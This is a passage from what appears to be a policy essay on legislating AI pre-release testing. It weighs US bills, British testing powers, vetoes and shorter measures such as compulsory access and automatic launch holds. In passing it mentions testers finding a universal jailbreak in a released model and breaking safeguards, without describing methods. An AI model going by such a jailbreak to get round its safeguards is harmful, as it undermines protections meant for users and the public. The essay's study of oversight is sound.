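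This objection is serious, but the problem looks fixable. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and each model needs six weeks of work by an expert team. That is 120 team-weeks, slightly more than two teams could do in a year without a break. Busy periods would require more teams, because releases can cluster. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on a single day in September. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the discussion draft behind FRONTIER would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current allocation.

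FRONTIER and MONITOR would move much of the work to private assessors. This would save public money, but the assessors would depend on developers for business. Khan noted that OpenAI's blueprint also relies on a private assessment industry that somebody would have to build from scratch. She suggested that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers.

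Officials could use a power to block releases to favour some companies over others. In June they were much harsher with Anthropic than with OpenAI. A statute that gave a cabinet secretary the final decision would not prevent favouritism, but it could make it easier to detect, because Congress and the courts could compare the Secretary's published orders on similar models. The unequal treatment in June is an argument against giving officials more power, although it happened under powers they already had.

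Licensing can protect large companies from new competitors, which can't afford the lawyers and test teams. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". FRONTIER partly addresses this problem, since only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an assessor. The objection seems to apply more strongly to MONITOR, unless its licences cover only the few strongest models. The secrecy of the August framework already helps incumbents.

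A US law would also do little about models from abroad. The Commerce Secretary could not recall the weights of GLM-5.2 from people who had already downloaded them. If a foreign model offered the same dangerous help, blocking an American one would hurt its developer and protect hardly anyone. But in July 2026 foreign models were still far behind the best American ones, judging by Kimi K3's results in the institutes' simulated network attack. If a model is well ahead of its foreign rivals, delaying its release by a few weeks could give defenders time to repair their systems.

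### The British debate

In November 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a "power to stop" among the gaps in the British system. The Ada Lovelace Institute has called for statutory powers since 2024. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has defended voluntary testing without ruling out legislation.

Some evidence supports Narayan's view. UK AISI has no legal powers, yet it has found more of the published weaknesses in American models than CAISI has, and developers have given it internal documents and experimental versions of their models that a reluctant company might withhold. But the institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its launch, and it regained early access only after Narayan lobbied Washington.

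A British law requiring early access might not have secured it in September, when the White House wanted new models kept from UK AISI. Anthropic and OpenAI, both headquartered in the United States, would have had to disobey one of the two governments or comply with both by launching later in Britain.

A British power to block releases would have a similar limit, because ministers could stop a company from offering a model to British customers but could not stop criminals abroad from using it to attack British hospitals. The power would be more useful as a bargaining tool, since a developer that wanted British customers and government contracts would have a reason to cooperate. Britain would have more leverage if it acted with other countries. European Union law already allows the European Commission to have a dangerous general-purpose model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market.

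### Powers short of a veto

Legislators could give testers several smaller powers without letting anybody stop a release indefinitely. One is compulsory access, under which a developer would have to hand over a new model before launch, both with its final safeguards and without them. FRONTIER would give private assessors access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and require them to report any significant limit on that access. Britain could adopt the reporting rule without compulsory access, and Parliament would then learn when a developer had refused access. The main drawback is the security risk, because testers can make mistakes, as UK AISI's July incident showed.

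A duty to respond to findings would have helped with GPT-5.5. FRONTIER would give a developer 14 days to describe in writing how it was responding to an assessor's recommendations, and the assessor another seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. Those documents would go to the assessor and the regulator. A public version of the duty would have required OpenAI to state whether UK AISI's universal jailbreak still worked on the released model. Customers could then have judged the answer, although the model would already have been on sale by then.

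Testers could also have a legal right to publish. It would need to protect them from their own government as well as from developers, since administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports. For private assessments, FRONTIER avoids this problem by requiring the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Federal and participating state officials could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they thought too broad. A developer could still cut material to protect trade secrets or national security, so disputes over redactions would probably be common.

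A short automatic hold would do the most to change what happens on launch day. For example, a law could bar a developer from launching until 14 days after testers received a working copy of the final version. It could allow one 14-day extension if the testers had broken the model's safeguards and not yet retested the repair. For GPT-5.5, the 14 days would not have started until OpenAI had supplied a correctly configured copy. UK AISI would have had at least two weeks with Fable 5's final safeguards instead of a few days. A developer that handed over its final version early would lose little or no time, and the 13 days between GPT-5.6's preview and its general release suggest that even a company that objects to a delay of this length can bear it. The hold would end automatically, so slow testers couldn't turn it into a ban. But the developer could then launch regardless of what the testers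 had found, and only a power to block would prevent that.
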